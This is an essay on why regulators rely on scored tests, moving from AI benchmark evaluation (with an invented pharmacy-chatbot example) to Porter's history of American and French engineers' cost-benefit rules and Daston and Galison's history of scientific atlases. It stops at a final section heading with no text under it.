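# Numbers in Place of Trust: Scored Tests in the Regulation of AI

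## What a scored AI evaluation is, and two explanations of its appeal

A scored evaluation of an AI system is a test that follows a fixed procedure and yields a number, which is often compared with a pass mark. Most current evaluations test large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text in reply to a written request (a prompt). A benchmark is a shared set of test items with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare their systems. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, describe AI oversight as largely built on this kind of measurement. A score can determine whether a product goes on sale or whether its maker has extra legal duties.

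A regulator might require a score because it wants accurate information or because it wants something it can defend. An accurate score would give it more information about the system than an inspector's opinion could. A defensible score would help it respond to a company or campaign group that refuses to take an inspector's word. A single score may serve both purposes, though it may serve one or both of them poorly.

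### A small test from start to finish

In an invented example, the pharmacy regulator of a small country has to decide which chatbots may answer customers' questions about non-prescription medicines. Its inspectors used to approve each product after talking to it for an afternoon. Manufacturers complained that the inspectors had favourites, and a patients' group that they approved everything. The regulator now requires a safety score of at least 90%.

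To choose the items, its staff first have to decide what "safe" means, including whether a correct reply is safe if it leaves out the advice to see a doctor. They then need 200 questions, which they could copy from the pharmacists' licensing exam, sample from recordings made at shop counters, or write around known dangers. Each choice gives a different test. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources, while 17.1% used any random sampling. The choice of questions also determines whom the test protects. If all 200 are in the majority language, the score doesn't show whether replies in other languages are safe. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, write of "hidden governance decisions" about whose harms matter and which languages and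 social groups need respect.

Next the staff run the system. They write the instructions that precede each question and choose settings, such as how much randomness goes into the choice of words and how much reasoning the model does before it answers. They also decide whether to give every chatbot the same instructions, which makes the comparison fair, or to give each the wording that suits it best, which shows more of what it can do. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, bases that choice on the purpose of the test. It also recommends several trials per question, because replies vary even with the randomness setting at zero. The regulator chooses five runs.

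Someone then has to mark 1,000 replies. Pharmacists could read them all, at some expense, and would sometimes disagree. If the questions were multiple choice, a program could mark the answers instantly by exact matching, which Bean and colleagues found in 81.3% of benchmarks. A second language model could mark free-text replies against a written grading scale. The International Network advises evaluators who automate the marking to check a sample against human judgments. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to test what a machine can score instead of what they wanted to know. The regulator uses a second model and has pharmacists check 100 of its marks.

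Suppose the chatbot answers 160 questions safely in all five runs, 24 in four runs, 10 in two runs and 6 in none. The rate still depends on the rule for counting these results.

| What the regulator counts | Score | Result at a 90% pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a safe reply in at least one run | 97% | Pass |
| Questions with a safe reply in most runs | 92% | Pass |
| Safe replies among all 1,000 | 91.6% | Pass |
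| Questions with a safe reply in every run | 80% | Fail |

Customers mostly ask once, which is a reason to use the average. The last row looks more sensible when one bad reply to a question could kill somebody.

Someone also had to choose the 90% pass mark. The staff may have borrowed it from the licensing exam, or set it so that the leading product would just pass. They also have to decide how to account for chance. If the 200 questions are a random sample of what customers ask, the usual 95% margin of error around the average runs from about 88.6% to 94.6%, so the product might have failed on another 200 questions. The staff must decide whether the whole range has to be above the pass mark or only the average. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The regulator uses the average, ignores the margin,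 and issues a certificate showing a score of 91.6%.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a test gives the same score. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. The pharmacy test is very reliable. The staff repeat it twice and get 91.3% and 91.8%, so all three scores fall within half a percentage point of each other.

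Then the regulator asks pharmacists to read 500 conversations between the chatbot and real customers, and they judge 340 (68%) safe. The test questions named the medicine, the dose and the patient's age in tidy sentences, but customers misspell the name and do not mention that they are pregnant, and the chatbot seldom asks. The test measured how well the chatbot recalls a leaflet, and repeating it would make that measurement more precise without helping anyone estimate the 68%. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) criticize actual practice on the same grounds in *The Law of Evaluation*, arguing that static benchmarks and short-term tests reveal little about real-world performance.

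A second test could agree with the first and be just as misleading. Three pharmacy tests made of tidy exam questions, for example, would produce scores that converge, but they would all share the same fault. Researchers do look for such agreement, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on benchmarks of one ability, such as mathematical reasoning, should converge somewhat if the benchmarks measure the same thing. Many benchmarks lack evidence of any kind. Only 53.4% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with some evidence of validity.

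Validity belongs to the conclusion drawn from a score, so a score that is valid for one purpose can be useless for another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics benchmark. A model's score could be taken as evidence that it can solve problems on maths tests or that it has a broader ability to reason, but the second claim needs much more support.

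For regulation, the most important distinction is between a system's rank and its absolute score. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, recalls a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a well-known benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Accuracy fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed. Moritz Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that rankings also carry over across many other image datasets even though absolute scores don't. Suppose a rival chatbot scores 84% on the pharmacy test and 59% with real customers. A shop can still use the test to choose the better of the two products, but the regulator can't use it because its rule depends on the absolute score. Hardt adds that even rankings have become less reliable with language models, because some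 were trained on more material resembling the test, and nobody outside the company can tell how much.

### Legitimacy

A decision, or the body that makes it, has legitimacy when the people it affects accept it as rightful. This is roughly how the sociologist Max Weber used the word, and it makes legitimacy a matter of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts Weber's usage with a normative one common among philosophers, in which legitimacy is a standard that an authority can fail to meet even if people accept it as rightful.

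In the pharmacy case, the manufacturers stop complaining and the patients' group welcomes the new rule, so the certificate has legitimacy in the factual sense. Given the 68%, it does not deserve that legitimacy. The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" people's beliefs, not merely when people believe in it. His objection carries some weight here, because the patients' group accepts the certificate in the belief that a chatbot with a pass advises customers safely, and so its acceptance is a mistake by its own standard. Abdu and Jacobs draw a similar distinction when they write that AI evaluations in their current form give "legitimacy in practice, not normatively".

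### The legitimacy account and the accuracy account

The legitimacy account of scores is that people adopt and keep a score because it makes decisions defensible to those who distrust the decider. Its best-known version comes from the historian of science Theodore Porter, whose *Trust in Numbers* (2020), first published in 1995, draws partly on the history of American and French engineers. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) gives the example of income tax. He imagines a body of experts who tell each citizen what to pay, and allows that they might do better than the tax rules. But assessments would differ from place to place, citizens would suspect abuse of power, and almost nobody can imagine living under such a system. On this account, people may prefer a rule even where judgment is more accurate. Porter writes that officials gain "a way of making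 decisions without seeming to decide", a phrase that Passi and Jackson (2018) quote in *Trust in Data Science*.

The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison studied the pictures in scientific atlases and showed that scientists began to prize results free of personal judgment only in the nineteenth century. They called this ideal mechanical objectivity. They distinguished it from trained judgment, which is interpretation by experts whose skill comes from experience, and from accuracy, since a procedure can exclude all personal judgment and still give the wrong answer.

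The accuracy account holds that people adopt and keep a score because it measures or predicts better than the available alternatives. Hardt's evidence on rankings supports this for machine learning benchmarks, where competition over image-recognition scores accompanied real progress for most of a decade. Which alternatives are available depends partly on an organisation's resources. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, recommends such tests particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. A regulator with four inspectors and sixty products has to compare the score with what those inspectors can do in the time they have. Even a mediocre test may well be more accurate than that, in which case its low demand on resources is part of the case for accuracy.

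Both explanations can be true of the same score. Porter grants that psychologists and sociologists took up statistics for "good scientific reasons" as well as for protection against suspicion. The pharmacy regulator might find that its score predicts bad advice better than the inspectors did and that the manufacturers stop complaining. Acceptance of the score may even depend on its accuracy, if the patients' group would withdraw its support once it learned of the 68%. So evidence that officials wanted protection from criticism gives no reason to think the score was wrong.

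### Where the accounts differ

The two explanations differ on where scores should be most common. If scores are a response to distrust, they should be most common where decision-makers face strong opponents, and groups whose members trust one another should manage without them. Porter's example of such a group is high-energy physicists. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes them as assessing one another by nuanced personal judgment, although few people are better at mathematics. If scores are used for accuracy, they should be most common where outcomes can be counted and are known soon enough to correct the score, regardless of whether the people involved trust one another. The physicists partly fit this explanation too, because they use numbers for particles, which they can measure very well, but rely on personal judgment to assess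 colleagues.

The two accounts also differ on who asks for the number. In the legitimacy account, the demand comes from outsiders such as legislators, courts, rivals and the public, or from an official who expects trouble from them. Gasser and colleagues describe this kind of demand when they explain that single overall scores are popular because regulators want definite thresholds and the public wants clear judgments. In the accuracy account, the demand comes from whoever bears the consequences of a wrong decision, and such people should keep using the score even in private, as developers do. Koyejo cites interviews in which practitioners in every setting used benchmarks to compare models, though those in product and policy work often thought the same benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions.

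A regulator who demands a pass mark anyway may have reasons other than avoiding blame. Koyejo points out that a company can try a product on itself before committing to it, whereas a regulator often has to demand standardised evidence in advance, from firms that have good reason to optimise for the test. Abdu and Jacobs note that the companies that build and sell AI also design and promote many of the evaluations, so the demand for scores doesn't come only from regulators. The legitimacy account can explain this, because a party under suspicion gains by offering to bind itself to a rule, especially one it expects to satisfy.

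The two explanations should differ most in what they predict when somebody shows that a score is invalid. People who wanted accuracy would repair the test, give it less weight or drop it. Those who wanted defensibility would keep it for as long as their critics accepted it, and would resist returning to open judgment even when judgment does better. Real cases are often less clear. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) quotes the observation that a widely used benchmark is hard to abandon "simply because people want to see comparisons" of new models with old ones. Keeping a benchmark for that reason fits either explanation, since a long series of comparable results has some value as measurement. Gasser and colleagues say that the standard response to a failed test is a better test, which we would expect both from people who want the truth and from people who only need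 a number. The cases that best separate the explanations are those in which officials chose the number although a better judge was available, or kept a score they had stopped believing.

### Four questions for each case

Motives are hard to observe, and officials rarely write down that they want protection from blame. Four questions that are easier to answer help to distinguish the two explanations.

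1. Who distrusted whom? In the pharmacy case, manufacturers and patients distrusted the inspectors, for opposite reasons. Where nobody distrusted the decider, the legitimacy account has little to work with.
2. Whose discretion did the number replace, and where did discretion go instead? Discretion is the freedom to decide a case as one sees fit. The inspectors lost theirs. The staff who wrote the questions, chose the counting rule and set the 90% gained some, and so did whoever wrote the grading scale for the second model.
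3. Did the distrustful party accept the result? A score can fail at this even when it is accurate, and a critic who has lost the argument over an inspector's opinion can start another over the choice of questions.
4. Did anyone check the score against the thing it stands for? A score is a proxy, something easy to measure in place of what one wants to know. For the pharmacy regulator the check was the reading of 500 real conversations, which its own 90% rule did not require.

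## American and French engineers: cost-benefit rules and public suspicion

Porter built his case in *Trust in Numbers* largely on a comparison of two groups of state engineers. The US Army Corps of Engineers, a branch of the army that also builds dams, levees and shipping channels for civilian use, came to work under detailed rules for comparing costs with benefits. The engineers of the Ponts et Chaussées, the French state corps for roads, bridges and canals, were calculating the public value of their works a century earlier, but they remained free to decide how to use the results. Both groups were good at mathematics, and Porter traces the difference to their political standing.

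Porter argues that strict rules of calculation are often a sign that a profession is weak. This reverses the familiar story that officials copied numerical methods from physics because physics was successful. The sociologist Trevor Pinch, reviewing Porter's book in 1996, valued it most for demystifying the idea that a science gains prestige as it becomes more mathematical.

### The Corps and the Flood Control Act of 1936

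Early in the twentieth century the Corps seldom had to defend its figures. According to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the book's chapter on the subject, the Corps's authority was usually enough, so it had little need for standard methods. The members of the congressional committees that oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts, and Porter writes that they generally did not examine its calculations very closely.

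In 1927 Congress told the Corps to study the country's major river basins. According to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), the Corps used some figures for benefits and costs in the resulting reports to discipline its growing programmes. This was more than a decade before the worst fights over its numbers, and the Corps seems to have been trying to choose projects well more than to defend itself against critics.

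Congress made the comparison of benefits and costs a legal standard in the *Flood Control Act, 1936*. The federal government was to build or take part in flood-control works if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the expected costs, and if people's "lives and social security" would otherwise suffer. From then on, the Corps had to find a benefit-cost ratio above one before Congress could authorise a flood-control project, and similar requirements for navigation and irrigation followed within a few years. The clause was still in the federal code in August 2026.

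The phrase "to whomsoever" let the Corps count gains to farmers and homeowners as well as money returning to the Treasury. But the clause doesn't list the benefits to count or specify an interest rate or method of estimation. The National Academies quotes Porter's remark that the act was a heroic attempt by Congress to control its "bad habits". If the bad habit was voting for dams as local favours, the legislators partly distrusted themselves and wanted a rule that would exclude some projects.

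### One dam and four ratios

A hypothetical dam would cost $1 million a year, including upkeep and interest on the construction cost. In an average year it would prevent $700,000 of flood damage, supply irrigation water worth $200,000, and generate electricity that the agency values at $200,000. A utility company objects that much of this electricity would come at night, when few customers want it, and puts its value at $80,000.

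| Benefits counted | Annual benefits | Benefits divided by costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood protection | $700,000 | 0.70 | Reject |
| Flood protection and irrigation | $900,000 | 0.90 | Reject |
| All three, with the agency's value for electricity | $1,100,000 | 1.10 | Build |
| All three, with the utility's value for electricity | $980,000 | 0.98 | Reject |

All four divisions are correct. The result depends on which benefits are counted and how a night-time kilowatt-hour is valued, and the 1936 clause specifies neither.

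The result of a cost-benefit analysis also depends on the interest rate, because a benefit that arrives later is worth less today. Around 1950 the Corps generally used a rate of 4 to 5% to convert uneven benefits into a yearly average. The Department of Agriculture used 2%, and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the dry western states, used 2.5%. A benefit of $1 million expected in thirty years is worth about $552,000 today at 2% and about $231,000 at 5%. An agency could therefore more than double the present value of a distant benefit by choosing the lower rate.

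### Rivals and uniform rules

The laws of the 1930s greatly increased spending on rivers, which attracted opponents. Utility companies saw public power stations as creeping socialism, and railroads objected to waterways that would take their freight. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings that had been cosy until then, and made the Corps explain how it sampled shippers, forecast traffic, estimated the savings over other transport and chose its interest rates. The utilities did raise the objection about electricity in the example above. They and the railroads won few of these disputes, according to Porter, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend a figure as the considered opinion of its engineers.

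Conflict with other agencies did more to change the rules. Several agencies had overlapping duties, and in California both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River. Under a presidential directive, the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits would decide which agency got the project. The two agencies measured these benefits by different methods and got contradictory results. Congress supported the Corps, while President Franklin Roosevelt supported the Bureau. Jerome Ravetz, in the Issues in Science and Technology review, adds that small and large farmers manipulated the rival analyses for their own ends. The open fighting lasted more than ten years.

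The agencies then tried to agree on a common method. In 1946 a committee representing them appointed a group to work out "mutually acceptable principles and procedures". The group reported in the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950). According to Porter's chapter on the Corps, negotiation failed to produce uniformity, so the agencies had to look for a basis in economic theory instead. They recruited academic economists, while the Bureau of the Budget, and later the courts, supervised the writing of the rules. The engineers lost some of their discretion to these outsiders. The economists' power was also limited, because critics could discredit them by showing that they had been arbitrary or creative.

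### French engineers with the theory and without the rule

French engineers had much of the theory of cost-benefit analysis long before 1936. They had often ranked public works by building cost, choosing, for example, the cheaper of two possible roads from Paris to Lille. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, this method may suit a private builder but ignores the road's benefits to everyone else. Jules Dupuit, an engineer of the Ponts et Chaussées, addressed the problem in an 1844 article on the utility of public works. Poinsot, in *Jules Dupuit (1804–1866)*, traces cost-benefit analysis to Dupuit's work and to debates among the corps's engineers about how to measure public utility.

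Outsiders pressed these engineers to turn their judgment into rules that anyone could apply. According to Hagendijk's 1999 review of Porter's book and its reception, the book argues that the engineers resisted successfully because they were a professional elite, firmly integrated into a centralised state. *From Technical Corps to Technocratic Power*, a history of the French state engineers, credits the École Polytechnique, founded in 1794, with giving them a unity and a collective identity that they had lacked. The school's students still lead the military parade in Paris on Bastille Day, and Downey and Lucena (2005), in *Engineering Cultures*, describe the graduates who enter the state administration as the country's highest-ranked occupation.

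Porter's thesis is about binding rules, and how much engineers calculated is a poor guide to how tightly rules bound them. A French engineer could calculate the value of a canal, weigh the result against what he knew of the district, and recommend a different canal. An American engineer had much less freedom to recommend a project whose ratio of benefits to costs came out at 0.98.

French history also complicates the thesis. *The engineer as judge* argues that French engineers in the eighteenth century were able to present themselves as impartial judges of the public interest by combining new mathematical methods with political economy. Calculation therefore helped create the standing that later protected their discretion. Porter could accept this, because displaying a rare skill is different from following a procedure that leaves the skilled person no choice. But it means that numbers can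 give authority to a strong profession as well as protect a weak one.

### Strangers, actuaries and physicists

Porter calls quantification "a technology of distance", meaning that a number can persuade people who have never met the person who produced it. Christianity Today's *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People* (1997), a review of his book, gives grain measures as an example. In eighteenth-century Europe, regions had their own bushel measures and regarded keeping them as a symbol of liberty. Local measures were hardly sufficient for trade over longer distances, and imposing common ones took the power of the state.

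Highly numerate people may oppose fixed rules. Victorian actuaries, who calculated insurance premiums and reserves, did so and largely got their way. After a series of insurance company failures and scandals, Parliament looked for a standard way to tell whether a company was sound. Experienced actuaries testified that this took judgment and discretion, and that uniform state rules might only produce uniform errors. They also argued, as Ravetz recounts, that too much openness would alarm the public needlessly, and proposed informal, private understandings with the government.

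American accountants made a similar case in the 1920s and 1930s and lost. Their leaders argued that accounts mislead without expert interpretation, but federal regulators feared that investors would lose confidence unless every company used the same categories. The profession had to set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, from dictating all the accounting rules.

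High-energy physicists are at the other extreme because they rely on personal judgments of one another, although Ravetz points out that lower-status staff do strictly disciplined technical work for them. Porter compares weaker disciplines to "societies of strangers", in which informal ways of settling an argument do not work well. In his account, statistical tests entered psychology partly through parapsychology, the study of telepathy and the like, whose claims were so suspect that its researchers needed any evidence of objectivity they could find. Porter calls this ideal of rule-bound research mechanical objectivity and treats it as protection from suspicious outsiders, whereas Daston and Galison use the term for a restraint that scientists impose on themselves.

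### The argument in steps

The cases support an argument with five premises.

1. Experts who decide public matters have to justify their decisions to people who can obstruct them.
2. Where those people trust the experts, a professional opinion is justification enough.
3. Where they do not, they suspect favouritism in any opinion, and weak experts cannot afford to ignore them.
4. A fixed rule of calculation leaves less room for favouritism, or appears to, so its results are harder to dismiss.
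5. Experts prefer to keep their discretion if they can.

Experts will therefore submit to fixed rules mainly where they are distrusted and too weak to resist, whether or not the rules improve their decisions.

The actuaries and accountants are good evidence for the fifth premise. Florin and Porter discussed it in interviews that began in 2017, and Porter described experts who disliked the "straitjacket of inflexible rules" but felt that they had no choice. The fourth premise is weaker. At the Kings River, the directive to decide by numbers gave the two agencies another thing to fight about. Ravetz writes that when railways opposed a waterway, the dispute became more about the quality of the expert witnesses than the details of their figures. A rule probably calms a dispute only after the parties have agreed on it, and the American agencies failed to agree for years.

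The thesis also risks circularity. In his 1996 essay, Porter suggests defining an elite as those entitled to exercise discretion over matters of public interest. Under that definition, the claim that elites keep their discretion is true of any country and explains nothing. The thesis needs a sign of standing that an observer could have noted before the dispute over rules began, such as the French engineers' schooling and place in the state, or Congress's early readiness to take the Corps's word.

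### Whether weak authority was the cause

A comparison of two countries cannot isolate one cause, and France and the United States differed in much besides the standing of their engineers. The Army Corps of Engineers faced a Congress whose members bargained over local projects, rival agencies with plans for the same rivers, and corporations with lawyers. Adding the actuaries and accountants doesn't settle the question, because both professions that escaped fixed rules were European and both that had to accept them were American, so any lasting difference between American and European politics could explain the pattern equally well.

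Democracy is one possible reason for the demand for figures. Nikolas Rose, in *Governing by Numbers* (1991), argues that modern mass democracy requires citizens who calculate and a public debate conducted in numbers. This would create demand for figures even where nobody particularly distrusted the engineers. Porter might not object, since he associates the culture of objectivity with democracy and pluralism. But Rose's explanation makes weak professional authority one part of a larger cause.

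Porter also cites a different explanation from the French social researcher Frédéric Le Play. In 1885, Le Play thought that hereditary aristocrats could govern almost by instinct, while newcomers to high office needed statistics to make up for their inexperience. If he was right, officials turned to numbers because they knew too little, which is closer to the accuracy account.

Comparing the Corps before and after about 1940 is more informative, since the country and the organisation stay the same. Its opponents became stronger around then, and demands for explicit methods followed, although the engineers had not suddenly become worse at their work. This is the best evidence for Porter's thesis, but the growth in spending complicates it, because larger projects made mistakes more expensive and so gave everyone a better reason to want accurate estimates.

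The need to coordinate could also explain some of the uniformity. Even two agencies that trusted each other completely would need to use the same interest rate for their dams to be comparable, much as grain merchants needed a standard bushel. Distrust better explains why the agencies couldn't settle the matter quietly and why the written rules became so elaborate.

Strong authorities also use numbers. Global Integrity summarises research by Lampland on Stalinist Hungary, where party officials tried to raise productivity through formal labour accounting but met indifference from farmers. Officials with that much power were hardly using numbers to appease critics. The case fits Porter's thesis only if the thesis requires weakness in the people who must produce the numbers, as with the American accountants, and not in those who demand them.

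Critics have objected to the choice of cases as well. Hagendijk reports that many of the book's more than forty reviewers liked it and some despised it. A 2021 review in La Vie des idées of a book by Olivier Martin complains that the prestige of Porter's arguments, and those of the French statistician Alain Desrosières, has kept people from seeing how diverse numbers are, and mentions measurement in physics and chemistry. This is a fair objection to the scope of Porter's thesis. An engineer who measures a river's height wants to know how high it is, while Porter's evidence concerns the later step, when somebody must put a price on the flood.

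Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, traces the demand for standardised calculation to "constrained political situations". This later formulation is more cautious than a simple law about weak elites, because it covers rival agencies and hostile hearings without requiring every user of a rule to be weak.

### Whether the rules stopped bad projects

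If the ratio stopped wasteful dams, then accuracy is part of the reason it survived. The ratio is applied at two stages, and at the second it can hold up a project that already has political support. The Corps seeks authorisation from Congress when a project's national economic benefits exceed its costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Benefit-Cost Analysis and the Discount Rate*. The Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2016) reports that projects Congress had already authorised could have uncertain prospects of construction money if their ratios fell below the executive branch's threshold at a 7% interest rate. At that rate, the distant $1 million benefit in the earlier example shrinks to about $131,000.

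It is harder to say whether the cost-benefit rule held up the right projects. That would require comparing forecast benefits with what finished dams delivered, and Porter's 1996 essay has no such comparison. Counting rejections would not be enough, because engineers who know the threshold may never submit their worst ideas, or may adjust the estimated benefits until a poor project passes.

The cost-benefit ratio probably removed some projects that nobody could have made look worthwhile, but it is much less convincing as a measure of which remaining projects were best. In an oral history, a veteran of the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers doubted whether decades of refinement had improved the answers, though he said "at least it looks better". He added that a congressman with a project in his own district cared less about the ratio than a colleague elsewhere who didn't want to pay for it. Political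 expedience still affected the Bureau of Reclamation's analysis of its Mid-State project after almost thirty years of refinement and criticism by economists. The Corps's analyses have also tended to undervalue environmental and social benefits, so some of the projects they screened out may have been good ones.

The rules did not always win acceptance. People in the Chehalis Basin of Washington state have quarrelled over flood control for more than a century. According to a Cato Institute article, which presents the basin as a typical case, cost-benefit analysis failed to relieve the deadlock and even contributed to it.

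Porter gives equal treatment as a reason for keeping such rules, independent of their accuracy or acceptance. In the conversations with Florin, he imagines a few officials awarding welfare payments according to their own sense of need. They might favour people close to them, and people seen as different would do especially badly, even without any ill will. A fixed rule at least treats like cases alike, and to that extent it may deserve acceptance even when an expert would sometimes decide better. Porter would still let professionals depart from a rule where following it literally would defeat its purpose. At the Kings River, the cost-benefit ratio did not yet provide even equal treatment, because the result for the same dam depended on which agency did the measuring.

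## Scientific atlases: the rise and limits of judgment-free images

Scientists have also given up their own judgment without pressure from hostile railroads or congressmen. The best-known evidence comes from scientific atlases, large illustrated books of the things a science studies, such as bones, flowers or X-rays. Students used an atlas to learn what a normal liver looks like, and experienced anatomists used it to remind themselves. No two livers are alike, so the atlas maker had to decide which one to show and whether to include its faults.

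Daston and Galison (1992) traced that decision from the eighteenth century to the twentieth in *The Image of Objectivity* and extended the history in their book *Objectivity* (2007). In their account, atlas makers first drew perfected types, then tried to keep their own judgment out of the picture, and later accepted that pictures need expert interpretation.

### Perfected skeletons

Bernhard Albinus, professor of anatomy at Leiden, published one of the most influential atlases in 1747. He chose a well-proportioned skeleton, cleaned and reassembled it, and checked the position of its bones against a very thin man who stood naked beside it. His artist then copied the bones square by square through a double grid. But Albinus corrected the skeleton's imperfections in the engravings, so they do not show it exactly as it was.

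Albinus cared deeply about accuracy. He believed his subject was the human skeleton in general, and that only someone who had examined many skeletons could distinguish its proper form from the peculiarities of one body. Daston and Galison call this ideal truth-to-nature. It made the atlas maker's judgment the main reason to trust the atlas, but it also let his preferences into the images. Albinus, for example, assumed that the perfect skeleton was male.

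### Worthington's splashes

*Objectivity* opens with the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who began in about 1876 to study what happens when a drop hits a surface. He sat in near darkness, let a drop fall, lit it with an electric spark at a chosen moment, and drew the image that stayed on his eye. Then he repeated this with a similar drop, lighting it at a stage about a thousandth of a second later. One series of thirty drawings follows a drop of mercury through a twentieth of a second. The drop spreads into about 24 neat rays, which join in pairs to make a ring with twelve lobes.

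By 1894 photographic plates had become sensitive enough for Worthington and his colleague R. S. Cole to photograph splashes. The photographs agreed with his earlier drawings in many details, but showed less regular splashes. In *The Splash of a Drop*, a lecture he gave that year, Worthington confessed that he had drawn many lopsided splashes but left them out of the published series because the same irregularity never occurred twice. He said that an observer comes to have in mind "an ideal splash" that may never happen.

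He also doubted his eyesight. When he flashed a photograph of an irregular splash onto a screen, most people said they had seen a regular star. Several times he had written "quite regular" about a splash that the camera recorded as irregular, although he added that the darkness needed for photography made it harder to see.

The untouched picture was therefore the more accurate record of an individual splash. The photographs also helped explain why the number of arms had seemed to vary, by showing that a splash repeatedly throws up new sets of arms. But mercury was so hard to light that only one photograph in the main mercury series showed any detail inside the drop. Worthington explained splashes by the tendency of a ring of liquid to break into evenly spaced drops. The drawings make this general pattern easier to see, even though a perfected drawing may not match any splash that anyone has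 seen.

### Torn tissue and yellow edges

Mechanical objectivity began partly as a way for scientists to control their artists. Anatomists had them trace photographs, or measured their drawings against the specimen, to keep them from inventing details. Later, the scientists began to distrust themselves in the same way. Galison (2006), in *Picturing Objectivity*, dates the ideal's main period from 1830 to 1930. Photography suited the ideal well but did not create it, since scientists were already turning against idealized pictures before photographs became common in medical atlases.

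The ideal of judgment-free images could require a scientist to publish something he knew to be wrong. In a chapter of *Objectivity in Science* (2015), edited by Padovani, Richardson and Tsou, Galison describes Otto Funke, a Leipzig physiologist who in the 1850s published drawings of what he saw through a microscope. Funke drew a yellow tint around the edges even though he knew his lens had produced it. In 1901 Alexander Bruce refused to mark the position of cells on his photographs of the spinal cord, although the marks would have helped his readers.

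Erwin Christeller went further in a 1927 atlas of healthy and diseased organs. He advised colleagues to send their specimens to the publisher for purely mechanical reproduction. He admitted that drawings had many advantages, and his own photographic process could reproduce only a limited range of colours. He still preferred photographs because he thought they were far better proof. He removed dust and cracks from the pictures but left the torn edges of the tissue, which he felt obliged to show as a limit of the technique.

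Daston and Galison conclude that atlas makers who had to choose often preferred bad colour and ragged edges to any suspicion of subjectivity. This had a benefit, because a reader who sees a torn edge has some reason to think that nobody retouched the rest, and can allow for the damage. Funke's yellow tint is harder to defend, because a reader who did not know it came from the lens might have thought it was part of the specimen.

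### Trained readers

A collection of untouched pictures is not much use to someone who can't tell which differences matter. To address this problem, Rudolf Grashey prominently featured rare but harmless variations in the X-ray atlases he published from 1905, so that doctors would learn the limits of the normal and not mistake an unusual bone for a diseased one. Atlas makers like Grashey distrusted their own judgment too much to publish a single typical picture, and in effect left the judging to the reader.

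Frederic and Erna Gibbs openly asked for such judgment in their 1941 atlas of electroencephalography, the recording of the brain's electrical activity as wavy lines. They recommended measurements wherever possible, but wrote that the most valuable instrument was a "seeing eye", which came from complete familiarity with the recordings, and that nobody could be competent without it. Galison writes in *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, an essay in the collection *Possible Minds* (2019), that early attempts to tell kinds of seizure apart by analysing the frequency of the waves could not match expert readers. He adds that trained observers also sorted the spectra of stars more accurately and consistently than any fixed procedure of the time.

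The 2007 book treats trained judgment as an ideal in its own right. It differs from truth-to-nature because people can learn it. Galison points out that one could take a course in reading brain waves, but nobody thought a course could turn a student into Goethe, who claimed to perceive the ideal form behind all plants. This makes trained judgment easier to check. Two readers can sort the same recordings separately and compare results, although readers trained on the same atlas may share its mistakes.

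### Objections to the three stages

These approaches to making atlases overlapped in time. In 1733 William Cheselden's artists were already tracing bones with a camera obscura, a box that projects an image onto paper. In 1774 William Hunter published pictures of particular dissected bodies, each showing the object, he said, "exactly as it was seen". Johannes Sobotta was still combining two or three specimens into one figure in 1902, and Christeller's strict atlas came out more than twenty years after Grashey had begun to rely on trained readers.

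Daston and Galison respond to the example of Hunter by saying that he chose individual bodies for their elegance and did not distrust his own judgment. He even accepted that a picture combining several bodies could be more precise. This is a good answer, but it means nobody can identify an atlas maker's ideal from the pictures alone, so the evidence depends heavily on prefaces, in which atlas makers were recommending their own books.

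Naming species is a harder case. Biologists attach each species' name to one preserved specimen, called its type. Early naturalists tied each name to the example they judged most typical, so when they disagreed, the same name could refer to different groups. During the nineteenth century, naturalists began to tie each name to an example chosen by whoever had first given the name, even if it later proved unusual. Daston and Galison count this as a victory for objectivity. But naturalists still used judgment to decide which animals or plants belonged to a species. They had removed it only from naming, because they needed to know that they were talking about the same thing. People can therefore adopt a strict rule to communicate without distrusting judgment in general.

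Another objection is that the word "objectivity" covers too much. Daston and Galison use the term "structural objectivity" for a movement in mathematics, physics and philosophy that, according to a review of their book in American Scientist, tried to exclude images altogether. This is not obviously the same ideal as Christeller's trust in photographs. Daston and Galison answer that every kind of objectivity suppresses some part of the self, though not always the same part, but that criterion is rather loose because almost any rule restrains somebody.

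Their main answer to the problem of dates is that the ideals accumulate. In the 2015 chapter, Galison says that mechanical objectivity "supplemented but did not eliminate" truth-to-nature, which in some ways continues today. He also calls his three-part summary an oversimplification. Accumulation makes the overlaps much less damaging, but it also makes the scheme less useful for prediction. If scientists have had all three ideals to choose from since about the 1930s, we cannot predict from the date alone which one a field will adopt.

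### Self-restraint and outside pressure

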